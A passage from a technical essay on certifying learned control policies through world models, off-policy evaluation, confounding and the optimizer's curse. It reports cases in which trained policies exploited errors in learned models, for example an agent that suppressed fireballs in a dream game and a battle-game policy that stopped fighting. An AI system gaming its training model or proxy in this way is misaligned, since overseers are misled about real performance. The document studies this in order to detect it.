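apart from logarithmic factors, where C is the coverage ratio and ε the permitted error. This is polynomial and therefore counts as efficient in theory. For the cart, with C = 100, two features and an error of 0.008, it comes to about 10^24 runs. The formula is a worst-case guarantee with unknown constants, so this says little about how an estimator would do in practice, but it cannot support a certificate.

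A world model is one way around these limits. According to Jia and colleagues, if the real environment is among the candidate models, the amount of data model-based methods need depends on coverage and on the number of candidates. This condition replaces an assumption about values with a stronger one about the dynamics, which is what the engineers wanted to test.

Engineers can check some of the conditions. For values that are linear in known features, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an error bound with a coverage term that can be computed from the log. The term is infinite when the equations for the value have no unique solution, so engineers can detect this case.

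### Testing a stream of new policies with Dejavu

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015, which uses off-policy evaluation to decide whether to deploy a new policy. The method computes a confidence bound on the new policy's performance from the current policy's data, and allows deployment only if the bound clears a threshold. The bound covers one test at a time, so the chance of deploying at least one unsafe policy grows as an organization tests more candidates.

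Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess presented in November 2026, extends the guarantee to an unlimited number of updates. A safe baseline policy operates in the real environment, and a simulator, which may be inaccurate, produces a candidate to replace that policy. Dejavu tests the candidate using only the baseline's real runs, so the test exposes nobody to the candidate.

Each step has a cost between 0 and c_max, and a policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost is at most a limit ℓ. For each real run of H steps, the method computes

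X = Σ_t γ^t · min(ρ_{0:t}, ρ_max) · c_t.

This is per-decision importance sampling with the cumulative weight clipped at ρ_max. Clipping keeps X within a known range, which the test requires. A small allowance covers costs after step H.

The test itself is a betting game. Let Y_n be the value of X for run n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale, less the allowance. A bettor starts with a capital K_0 of 1 and stakes part of it on each run costing less than m:

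K_n = K_{n−1} · ( 1 + λ_n · (m − Y_n) ).

The bettor chooses the stake λ_n before seeing the run. If the true average is m or higher, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the capital does reach 1/α, that is strong evidence that the average cost is below the limit, and Dejavu promotes the candidate. With α = 0.05, the capital has to grow 20-fold. The guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once, so the operators can check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

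Errors can still add up over repeated tests. With 20 tests at 5% each, the bound on the total error rate reaches 100%. Dejavu divides a lifetime error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. After a refusal, the next candidate can be tested on the same data, with an error rate fixed before the data were collected. After a promotion, the successful test's error rate passes to the next test, because a correct promotion cannot have been unsafe. Over a long series of promotions, the error rate for each test therefore levels off at about 65% of the whole budget instead of shrinking to zero.

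The simulator plays no part in computing X, which uses real costs and the action probabilities of two known policies. A bad simulator produces bad candidates, and these fail the test or need more data to pass. On average, a promotion takes at least

2 · ln(1/α) · Γ / s

real runs, where s is the candidate's margin below the cost limit and Γ is the distance from the limit to the largest possible X. For a simulated running robot in the experiments, a candidate with an expected cost of 4 and a limit of 5 would need at least 2,100 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. Widely varying weights can raise the number further. Tangri and Calliess decided against a doubly robust version because it would triple the range of X and at least double Γ, even when its predictions were good.

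Dejavu was tested in three environments, each with an overly optimistic simulator. On the icy lake, for example, moves succeed half the time in the simulator but only 30–40% of the time in the "real" environment, which was also simulated. Each method ran with 20 random seeds.

| Environment | Cost of 1 for each step | Cost limit | Real steps used (average) | Retained mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
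| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | In a hazard or by a wall | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | On an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its permitted 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy (7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the initial policy), and it earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. High-confidence policy improvement was safe but hardly improved its policy. SPiDR, which trains in simulation with a penalty where randomized simulators disagree, was also safe, but its penalty needed tuning in each real environment. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. Twenty seeds are a weak test of a 10% guarantee, because even zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate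 of up to 14%.

The last column of the table shows a more serious qualification. Without the clip, the cumulative weights average exactly 1. The retained mass is their average after clipping, so a value below 1 means that the clip removed some of the candidate's behavior from the calculation. This makes X too low and the candidate look safer than it is. The formal guarantee assumes that the clip never takes effect, but it did in all three environments. Tangri and Calliess limit the resulting bias to

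c_max · Σ_t γ^t · (1 − retained mass at step t).

With a retained mass of 0.80 at every step, the formula gives a bias of 20 for the running robot, four times its cost limit. The actual bias was probably much smaller, because the formula assumes the maximum cost wherever the clip removes weight, and safe policies rarely incur any cost. Still, the evidence that these runs were safe comes partly from the experimental results, not only from the theorem.

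In the cart example, a single fast step has a weight of 90, but the experiments clipped weights to a ceiling of about 2.7. With that ceiling and no discounting, the expected value of X is about 0.14%, although the new policy collides in 30% of runs. Given enough data, the test would approve the policy under a 1% limit. The retained mass would reveal the problem, since it is only 13% at the first step and 3% at the third. If the old controller had never gone fast, no ceiling would help, and the average weight at the first step would be 0.1 because only a tenth of the new policy's choices would appear in the data. An operator should therefore treat a low retained mass as a reason to refuse the candidate, even if it passes the test.

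Dejavu keeps the weights small by penalizing candidates during training for departing from the baseline. Larger changes must then be made in stages, with each promoted policy producing the data for the next test. The cart's policy could not change much this way, because its collision rate already reaches about 1% when 2% of its steps are fast. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the environment does not change, which Tangri and Calliess acknowledge is untrue of many systems that operate continuously.

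### A sepsis policy judged from hospital records

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the best survival rates. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

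The evaluation drew criticism in 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published further details of their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Evidence of this kind can be confounded when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that 20% of patients are gravely ill in a way that doctors notice but the records do not show. Whatever the dose, 40% of these patients die, compared with 10% of the others. If doctors happen to give the recommended dose to 90% of the less ill patients but only 30% of the gravely ill, mortality will be 12% among patients who received that dose and 29% among the rest. The policy would look lifesaving even though the dose makes no difference. Importance weights would not correct this, because they depend only on recorded states. Bannon and colleagues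 point out that randomized treatment removes such confounding, but most causal questions have to rely on records of ordinary decisions.

Long treatments cause the same problem as long cart runs. If a policy recommends one specific dose at each decision, a patient who received a different dose even once gets a weight of zero. With 15 decisions and an even chance of a match at each, only about one patient in 33,000 would count toward the estimate, so even a large database may contain only a handful of relevant patients.

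Later work has not removed these problems. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) still describes a "severe evaluation challenge" for learned sepsis policies. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports on a newer system, trained on records from more than 3,500 patients and checked on nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose care matched its recommendations had significantly lower in-hospital mortality. Testing on new patients guards against overfitting, but the comparison has the same bias if doctors in the other hospitals also react to signs that the records omit.

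The AI Clinician's developers went on to prospective studies. According to a trial description on Syfrah, they first ran it in "shadow mode", showing its recommendations for batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, and then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Veeva's registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists 64 participants, counting both patients and the senior doctors who evaluate the system. A study of that size can test whether doctors consider the recommendations acceptable, but it is too small to confirm a fall in mortality from 13% to 5%.

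## Assumptions that extend a model beyond its data

If the cart's log contained no fast steps, neither reweighting nor off-policy evaluation could reveal anything about driving fast. The world model would still estimate a collision risk for fast steps, but that estimate would depend on an assumption, possibly one nobody chose deliberately. Engineers may assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, or that known laws and rules still apply. They usually also assume that the old operators did not act on information missing from the log, and that the environment will not react to the new policy. These assumptions can fail in different ways, so each needs its own test.

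### Smoothness

Let the model's error at a point be the difference between the real next state and the predicted one. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this error can change: between two points at distance d, it changes by at most L · d. An error measured at a logged point therefore limits the error nearby:

error at new point ≤ error at logged point + L · distance.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound to define a region in which a planner may trust a learned model. In its one-dimensional example, the error at the training points is at most 0.1161, no point in the region is more than 0.3633 from a training point, and L is 0.1919. The error anywhere in the region is therefore at most 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633, or about 0.186.

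L is difficult to find. Knuth and colleagues draw batches of random pairs of points, record the steepest change in error in each batch, and fit these maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit. If a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the distribution, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for that limit as L. The confidence level is strictly valid only as the batches become infinitely large. The method also needs independent samples from the whole region where the bound will apply, so it can bound the error between samples but not in a region that has none.

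If the distance between slow and fast steps in the cart example is counted as one unit, L would have to be below 0.00044, because the tolerance of 0.0004 allows an error of about 0.00044 on fast steps. The true change is 0.0199, about 45 times that limit. Engineers who estimated L from slow steps alone would get roughly zero, because the model is exact on all of those steps.

Where samples are dense, the bound can work well. In a two-dimensional simulation, Knuth and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 points from an L-shaped region. When plans stayed in the trusted region and feedback corrected small deviations, the system never strayed more than 0.199 from the intended path, within the guaranteed limit of 0.215. A planner that ignored the region strayed by 8.7 on average. But the method assumes a deterministic environment. With random noise, two identical inputs can have different outcomes,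 which makes the estimated L infinite.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extend the approach to random systems. They compare a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator f̂, whose next state also depends on random noise w, and look for a function γ such that

| E_w[ f̂(x, u, w) ] − f(x, u) | ≤ γ(x, u)

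for every state x and input u. To find it, they cover the state space with small balls, run the simulator many times from the center of each ball with every possible input, and fit γ so that it lies above the observed average gaps. They then add a Lipschitz allowance for the states between the centers and a margin for sampling error. A controller designed for f can treat γ as a disturbance of limited size.

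They tested this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A controller based on their earlier gap function, which ignored noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper states a guarantee of 95.95%, but this covers only the average path, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, if a cart swerves left in half its runs and right in the other half, its average path goes straight down the aisle. The proof also applies its probability bound to one state and input at a time, which does not establish that γ holds at all of them together. Finally, the gap is between a model and a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring it against the real world to future work.

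The method needs more data than any log of real operation could supply. Covering the robot's three-dimensional state space with balls of the stated radius, 0.017, takes at least 4.9 million balls. Simulating each of the 441 inputs 1,000 times for every ball takes more than two trillion steps, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.7 hours that the paper reports for data collection. Halving the radius would multiply the number of balls by eight, and by more if the state had more dimensions.

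### Physical laws

Engineers routinely predict how a bridge or an aircraft will behave under conditions that nobody has tried. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains what can justify this. Most physical models combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of momentum, with less reliable empirical parts, such as a friction law. The combined model can extrapolate as long as each empirical part stays within the range in which engineers have calibrated and tested it. The range applies to the part rather than the whole system, so engineers can use a viscosity measured in a small laboratory instrument to predict a flow that nobody has observed.

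A cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Engineers can therefore predict, without any fast runs in the warehouse, that doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. But the deceleration depends on the tires and the floor. If engineers have measured it only at low speed, the prediction assumes that grip does not change with speed. They can test that assumption separately, on a test stand or an empty floor.

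Oliver and colleagues also put the model's uncertainty inside its empirical part, so that what engineers learn about braking force from one kind of stop carries over to their predictions for another. A more common method adds a statistical correction to the model's outputs and fits it to observations, but such a correction gives no information about a quantity that nobody has observed. Oliver and colleagues still recommend some tests of the complete system, because these can reveal effects that nobody thought to model, such as a load that slides forward under hard braking.

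The structure built into a model has to cover the change that the new policy makes. Wang (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, built general laws about energy into a model and let it learn the rest from data. On a held-out change to a physical parameter, the model predicted the result 2 to 17 times better than a linear model. When Wang changed parameters without giving the model information about how they enter the equations, its errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than on familiar data, whereas models given this information succeeded.

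A model trained only to predict may not learn the underlying laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets but implied a nonsensical law of force. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) gives the general reason that two systems can look the same throughout the training data and still respond differently to an intervention. Accurate predictions on logged data are therefore weak evidence that the model contains the law needed for extrapolation.

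### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to specific models made by people |
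| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The cart's model is at Level 1. An audited causal model at Level 3 would include links from speed to stopping distance and from stopping distance to collisions, and an expert would notice if the first link were missing. Level 5 suits narrow properties. For example, a proof that the controller never commands a speed above some limit holds whatever the floor is like.

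One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The higher levels need less data about the new policy's behavior but are much harder to build. Physics alone does not settle every safety question. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

### The chess argument

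One participant in discussion of the framework answered the worry about unfamiliar situations by arguing that a situation new to the policy need not be new to the world model. For example, the rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play. A network could learn the rules from a modest number of games, engineers could estimate statistically how often it gets them wrong, and a verifier could then prove that a chess program cannot lose within n moves. The program may reach positions that nobody has seen, but each piece still moves the same way. The participant acknowledged that chess is a toy example and that the program might exploit the remaining errors in the learned rules.

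Some evidence suggests that rules carry over to unfamiliar situations better than skill does. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to choose moves, using data that excluded certain kinds of position, such as boards with three white queens. All its moves were legal on familiar positions, and 96% to 99.6% were legal on most types of unfamiliar board. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched the first choice of Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

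This network is a policy, so the test measures only indirectly how well it has learned the rules. The error rates would also be far too high for a certificate. If errors were independent, a model that was wrong on 3% of moves would have only about a 54% chance of getting 20 moves in a row right. On the unfamiliar chess puzzles, every illegal move involved a pinned piece, which may not move because that would expose the king. The network had learned how the pieces move but sometimes missed this exception.

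Missing exceptions matter most when skilled play leads to the situations where they apply. In Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model writes the rules of a game as a program, and a planner uses that program to search for good moves. Aguilar Martín, in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), tested the usual check on such programs, whether they reproduce a sample of random games. In a small chess-like game, he added a rule that after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of skilled ones.

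If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, the probability that a sample of N games includes none of them is (1−r)^N. For 40 games and an r of about 2.5%, that is about 36%. Aguilar Martín had a language model write the program 20 times from instructions that omitted the rule. Nine of the programs passed the check with perfect accuracy, and none of their samples contained a game that the rule decided. A planner using these programs won 34.5% of its games against one using the true rules, when an even match would give about 50%. Showing the language model more examples did not help, because it translated the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one.

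Small games with complete instructions showed no such gap. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Even in larger games, a rule that matters to skilled players usually comes up in random play too. The chess argument therefore works best when the rules are complete and written down, or when the test games resemble those the policy will play. In another game, built to expose this problem, replacing one of 2,000 random games with a skilled one made the check reject a faulty program.

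The main advantage of the chess example is that anyone can set up an unusual position and look up which moves are legal, so the model can learn from positions that no policy would reach. The cart's model learns only from the old controller's log, so it has no more data on fast driving than the policy does. The argument would apply to the cart if its model had another source of knowledge about fast driving, such as braking tests.

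### Hidden confounding

Sometimes the log contains plenty of fast steps and is still misleading. Take a variant of the cart in which human operators chose the speed. The aisle ahead is clear 80% of the time, and the operators go fast only when they can see that it is clear. The log records the speed but not the state of the aisle. On a fast step, the collision risk is 0.0001 if the aisle is clear and 0.0996 if it is not. The new policy cannot see the aisle either, so its risk on a fast step is

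0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0996 = 0.02.

This is the true fast risk from the original example. But every fast step in the log took place in a clear aisle, so the fast risk in the log is 0.0001, exactly what the model predicts. A log with a million fast steps would contain about 100 fast collisions and give a precise estimate of the wrong risk. The model would pass any test on held-out data, and weighting the fast steps more heavily would not change the result.

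The state of the aisle is an unobserved confounder, like the severity of illness that doctors notice but hospital records omit. In Bannon and colleagues' notation, the log gives P(collision | fast), while the certificate requires P(collision | do(fast)), the risk when the speed is set without regard to the aisle.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the neglect of confounding to the standard theory, which assumes that the learner chooses its own actions and so rules out confounding. Logs of other people's decisions are not guaranteed to be free of it. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the same point about dynamics. The frequencies in a log equal the real transition probabilities only if there are no unobserved confounders, and adding good-quality data of the same kind does not fix the problem.

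Engineers can ask how strong the confounding would have to be to invalidate the certificate. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) describes the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of an action by at most a factor Λ. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Λ = 5, the operators could have avoided going fast in exactly the situations that would have ended in a collision, making those situations up to about five times rarer in the log. For rare events like these, the true collision risk of going fast could then be up to about five times the logged risk.

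To keep collisions below 1% of runs, the new policy's fast risk must stay below about 0.00055. If the fast risk estimated from a very large log is 0.0001, the certificate holds only when Λ is below about 5.5. Λ could easily be higher than that if operators look before they speed up. In the example, they never go fast in a blocked aisle, so no finite Λ is large enough.

The log does not determine the right value of Λ. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized trials to detect confounding and put a lower bound on its strength, which rules out values of Λ that are too small. The bounds on the policy's value also become very wide over many decisions, because a factor of 2 at each of 20 steps can multiply to about a million. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020)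 gets more useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor mainly affects one decision, and applies this method to simulated sepsis treatment, among other cases. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises treating a wide range as a reason not to trust the evaluation until new data resolve the confounding.

Engineers can remedy this by recording what the operators could see. If the log included the state of the aisle, they would notice that it contains no fast steps in blocked aisles, and the hidden confounding would become an ordinary gap in coverage. Engineers can also randomize the action. If a coin flip sets the speed, the speed no longer depends on the aisle, and 100 fast steps chosen this way would include at least one collision 87% of the time. Those steps would be more informative than a million steps from the operators, but they would also cause two collisions on average,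 so engineers need to plan where and how to collect them.

### Environments that react

The methods so far assume that the environment responds to each action the same way whichever policy is running, so the real dynamics cancel out of the importance weights. This assumption can fail when the environment contains people or other systems that learn.

The economist Robert Lucas described the problem in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the equations partly reflected what people expected under the old policies, so a new policy would change the equations. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher inflation and adjust wages and prices,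 and the relationship can disappear. Lucas's critique led many economists to model people's goals and constraints, which should change less when policy does.

Machine-learning researchers study a similar effect under the name performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020. A traffic forecast, for example, changes which roads drivers take. In the version for policies, the transition probabilities P_π(s′ | s, a) also depend on the deployed policy π. A log from the old policy gives information only about P under that policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the environment often changes arbitrarily when opponents or followers adjust to a learner.

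Suppose a safer cart has a collision risk of 0.0004 per step, and 0.8% of its runs end in a collision, which is within the 1% limit. Over some weeks, people in the warehouse learn that it always brakes for them, and they start walking in front of it twice as often. If the risk also doubles, 1.6% of runs end in a collision, although neither the cart nor its policy has changed. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. People's reactions can also reduce the risk, for instance if they keep away from fast carts.

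One response is to deploy the policy, collect new data, refit the model and optimize again. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that repeating this process aims for a stable policy, one that remains the best choice in the environment it creates, but that such a policy can be worse than another that would have created a better environment. A stable policy can also be unsafe. A certificate has to hold in the environment the policy creates, including after people have adapted.

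Engineers cannot test for such reactions with a log from one unchanging policy. Records from before and after an earlier change, such as a new speed limit, may show whether people behaved differently in the same situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people as a set of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every behavior in the set. If the set allows people to do anything, no proof can hold for a moving cart, because someone could always run into its path. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviors, for example by assuming a maximum walking speed. They can check that limit by measuring how fast people walk before the cart is introduced and after they have become used to it.

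## Checking whether the policy exploits model errors

The checks so far are the same however engineers produced the policy. But an optimizer has usually selected the policy for its high score in the world model, and this selection favors policies whose scores the model overestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5, so the policy with the best score looks about 2.5 units better than it is. The average overestimate is 0.85 with 3 policies and 4.9 with a million. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which describes it for decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value.

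Choosing the policy that scores best in a world model can lead to certifying an unsafe policy, even if the model's errors are modest. Suppose 100 candidate policies all collide in 2% of runs, and the model's estimates of this rate have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 0.75%, so that candidate will pass a 1% limit that none of the candidates actually meets.

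The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the top score then partly reflects a better option. Smith and Winkler's simulations showed this, and the result still held after *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a programming error in them. If the true values of the 100 policies vary as much as the errors do, the winner's score is about 3.5 units above the average and its true value about 1.8 units above, so half of its apparent advantage is real. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the history of the idea, the 2006 paper and a similar one a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method pulls each score toward the average, by more when the scores are noisier. Here it would halve each score's distance from the average.

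This correction needs an estimate of the size of the errors, and the simple version assumes that the errors are independent. In the cart example, every fast policy benefits from the same error, so comparing fast policies with one another would not reveal it.

More simulation does not help either, because a wrong collision risk is the same in every run. A million simulated runs of the cart would only estimate the wrong collision rate more precisely. By contrast, *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that when rewards contain fresh, zero-mean random noise, a standard training method still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows.

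### Policies that exploited a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game. In the game, monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from 10,000 runs of a random policy. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought the agent's access to the model's internal state made the problem worse, because it gave the agent an efficient way to find movements that manipulate the model.

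They then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the nearly perfect score in the model did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, so a high score took no clever manipulation. The cart's model has a similar fault. Raising the temperature added randomness and made the model harder to exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find out which temperature worked best.

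Tests inside the model may reveal little about whether a policy is exploiting the model's errors, as a recent case shows. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. After every training update, the policy played 60 real games from its stronger side. In two runs, its wins repeatedly rose to about 30, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. The two runs needed nine restarts in total.

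During these collapses, the policy appeared to improve steadily in the model. During the slower run's collapse, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with the reward in the model, and no other quantity measured in the model correlated much better. Real wins correlated more strongly with real kills (0.84) and real deaths (0.82), because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the training objective penalized deaths, so avoiding fights appeared to be a good strategy. Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for deaths and keeping the policy close to the earlier version that performed best in real games. The study covers one game and one opponent, with a single run of each main configuration.

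The optimizer's curse also affected the real games. The policy with the best results on the 60 games used to choose between versions won 45% of them, but it won only 34% of 300 games that were not used for any selection. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors for a 60-game sample, roughly as expected when picking the best of 15 to 20 equally good versions.

Robotics researchers report the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate over a simulated run and that the policy can exploit them, and *HaWMPO* (2026) penalizes segments of simulated runs that appear badly hallucinated. But training in a flawed model can still help. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks, such as stacking cups and inserting test tubes. On the real robot, policies trained in a model with corrected physics succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the initial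 policy and 12 points more often than policies trained in the uncorrected model. Training in the uncorrected model therefore improved the success rate by 8 points on average.

### When a model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

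J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In words, reality strictly prefers one policy and the model strictly prefers the other.

Whether the cart's model is exploitable under this definition depends on what the value measures. Suppose a fast step earns 1 point, a slow step earns 0.5 and a collision loses 100. In the model, a fast step is worth 1 − 100 × 0.0001, or 0.99 points, and a slow step 0.49. In reality, a fast step is worth 1 − 100 × 0.02, or −1 point. Fast driving therefore ranks first in the model but last in reality, so the model is exploitable. If the value is only the probability of avoiding a collision, the model gives every policy the same value. This tie doesn't count as a reversal, so the model is not exploitable under the definition, even though its certificate is badly wrong.

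The paper's main theorem concerns sets of policies in which engineers can adjust the action probabilities freely, at least by small amounts around some policy. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. (The same goes for a reality that gives all policies the same value.)

The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ at each policy, which are the directions of change that most quickly improve real performance and performance in the model, respectively. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises Ĵ and lowers J. Small steps in that direction and its opposite then give two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite orders. If no such reversal exists, the gradients must point the same way wherever neither is zero. The hard part of the proof is showing that the two rankings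 are then identical everywhere. This holds because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

Limiting the search to sensible policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best achievable, and the set of policies that almost always choose the same action in each state. It does not cover a finite list of candidates, which may or may not contain a reversed pair. The paper leaves open which conditions guarantee that a finite list has no reversed pair when the model's ranking of the candidates differs from the real one, for example because two candidates tie in only one of the rankings.

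The theorem does not show that a reversal is large or that an optimizer will find one. The steps in the proof can be arbitrarily small, so the two policies in a reversed pair may be practically identical. If the gradients are 30 degrees apart, reversed pairs exist, but a small step along the model's gradient still improves real performance. Such a step reduces real performance only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

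A certificate also depends on the policy's predicted collision rate, not only on its rank. A model that predicts half of each policy's true collision rate ranks the policies correctly but can certify one that exceeds the limit.

### The safe horizon

A second definition excludes small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if it and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with both margins greater than ε. The model's errors in the two policies' values must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. The tight version of the simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value, so it also bounds the size of a reversal.

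Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the model's one-step error, measured as total variation distance, is at most δ for every state and action. Then no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective run length 1/(1−γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

The paper calls this the safe horizon. A simpler sufficient condition is that the effective run length is below √(ε/δ), so doubling the run length requires a model four times as accurate. By the same rule, reversals can be as large as δ/(1−γ)², which gives the earlier figures of 100δ and 10,000δ.

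The cart's largest one-step error is 0.0199. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated reversal of 1 point, the safe horizon is 8.1 steps, and the square-root rule gives 7.1.

Actual reversals can be much smaller than the exact formula or the square-root rule allows. The paper includes two small examples at γ = 0.9, where the maximum possible return is 10.

| Largest one-step error | Largest actual reversal | Exact limit | Square-root rule |
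| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

The model with the larger one-step error has the smaller reversal. No better general limit exists, since the paper also constructs a case that reaches the exact limit. Engineers have to test a particular policy to learn whether it has benefited from the model's errors.

### Scoring the policy in a second model

The simplest test is to evaluate the policy in a second model, fitted to data that played no part in choosing the policy. If the second model's errors are independent of the first model's, the optimizer has not selected for the second model's errors. In the example with 100 equally good policies, the winner's score would fall from 2.5 to about 0 on average. The drop is an estimate of how much the policy gained from the first model's errors.

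For the cart, engineers could split the log into halves of about 50 fast steps each and fit a model to each half, with a separate collision risk for each speed. There is a 36% chance that the first half contains no fast collision, in which case an optimizer using the first model will choose to go fast. There is a 64% chance that the second half contains at least one fast collision, in which case the second model will estimate a risk of at least 2% per fast step and predict collisions in about 30% or more of the new policy's runs.

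If both models instead have a single risk for all speeds, the second one will typically estimate a risk of about 0.03% per step and predict collisions in 0.6% of runs, so the policy will meet the 1% limit. Training the models on separate data does not correct an error that comes from their shared architecture. Errors can also come from shared data, and using different architectures does not correct those. For example, if the old controller never went fast, or human operators went fast only when they could see a clear aisle, both halves of the log have the same defect. Two video models built on the same pretrained network may also share its mistakes, even if engineers fine-tune them on different recordings.

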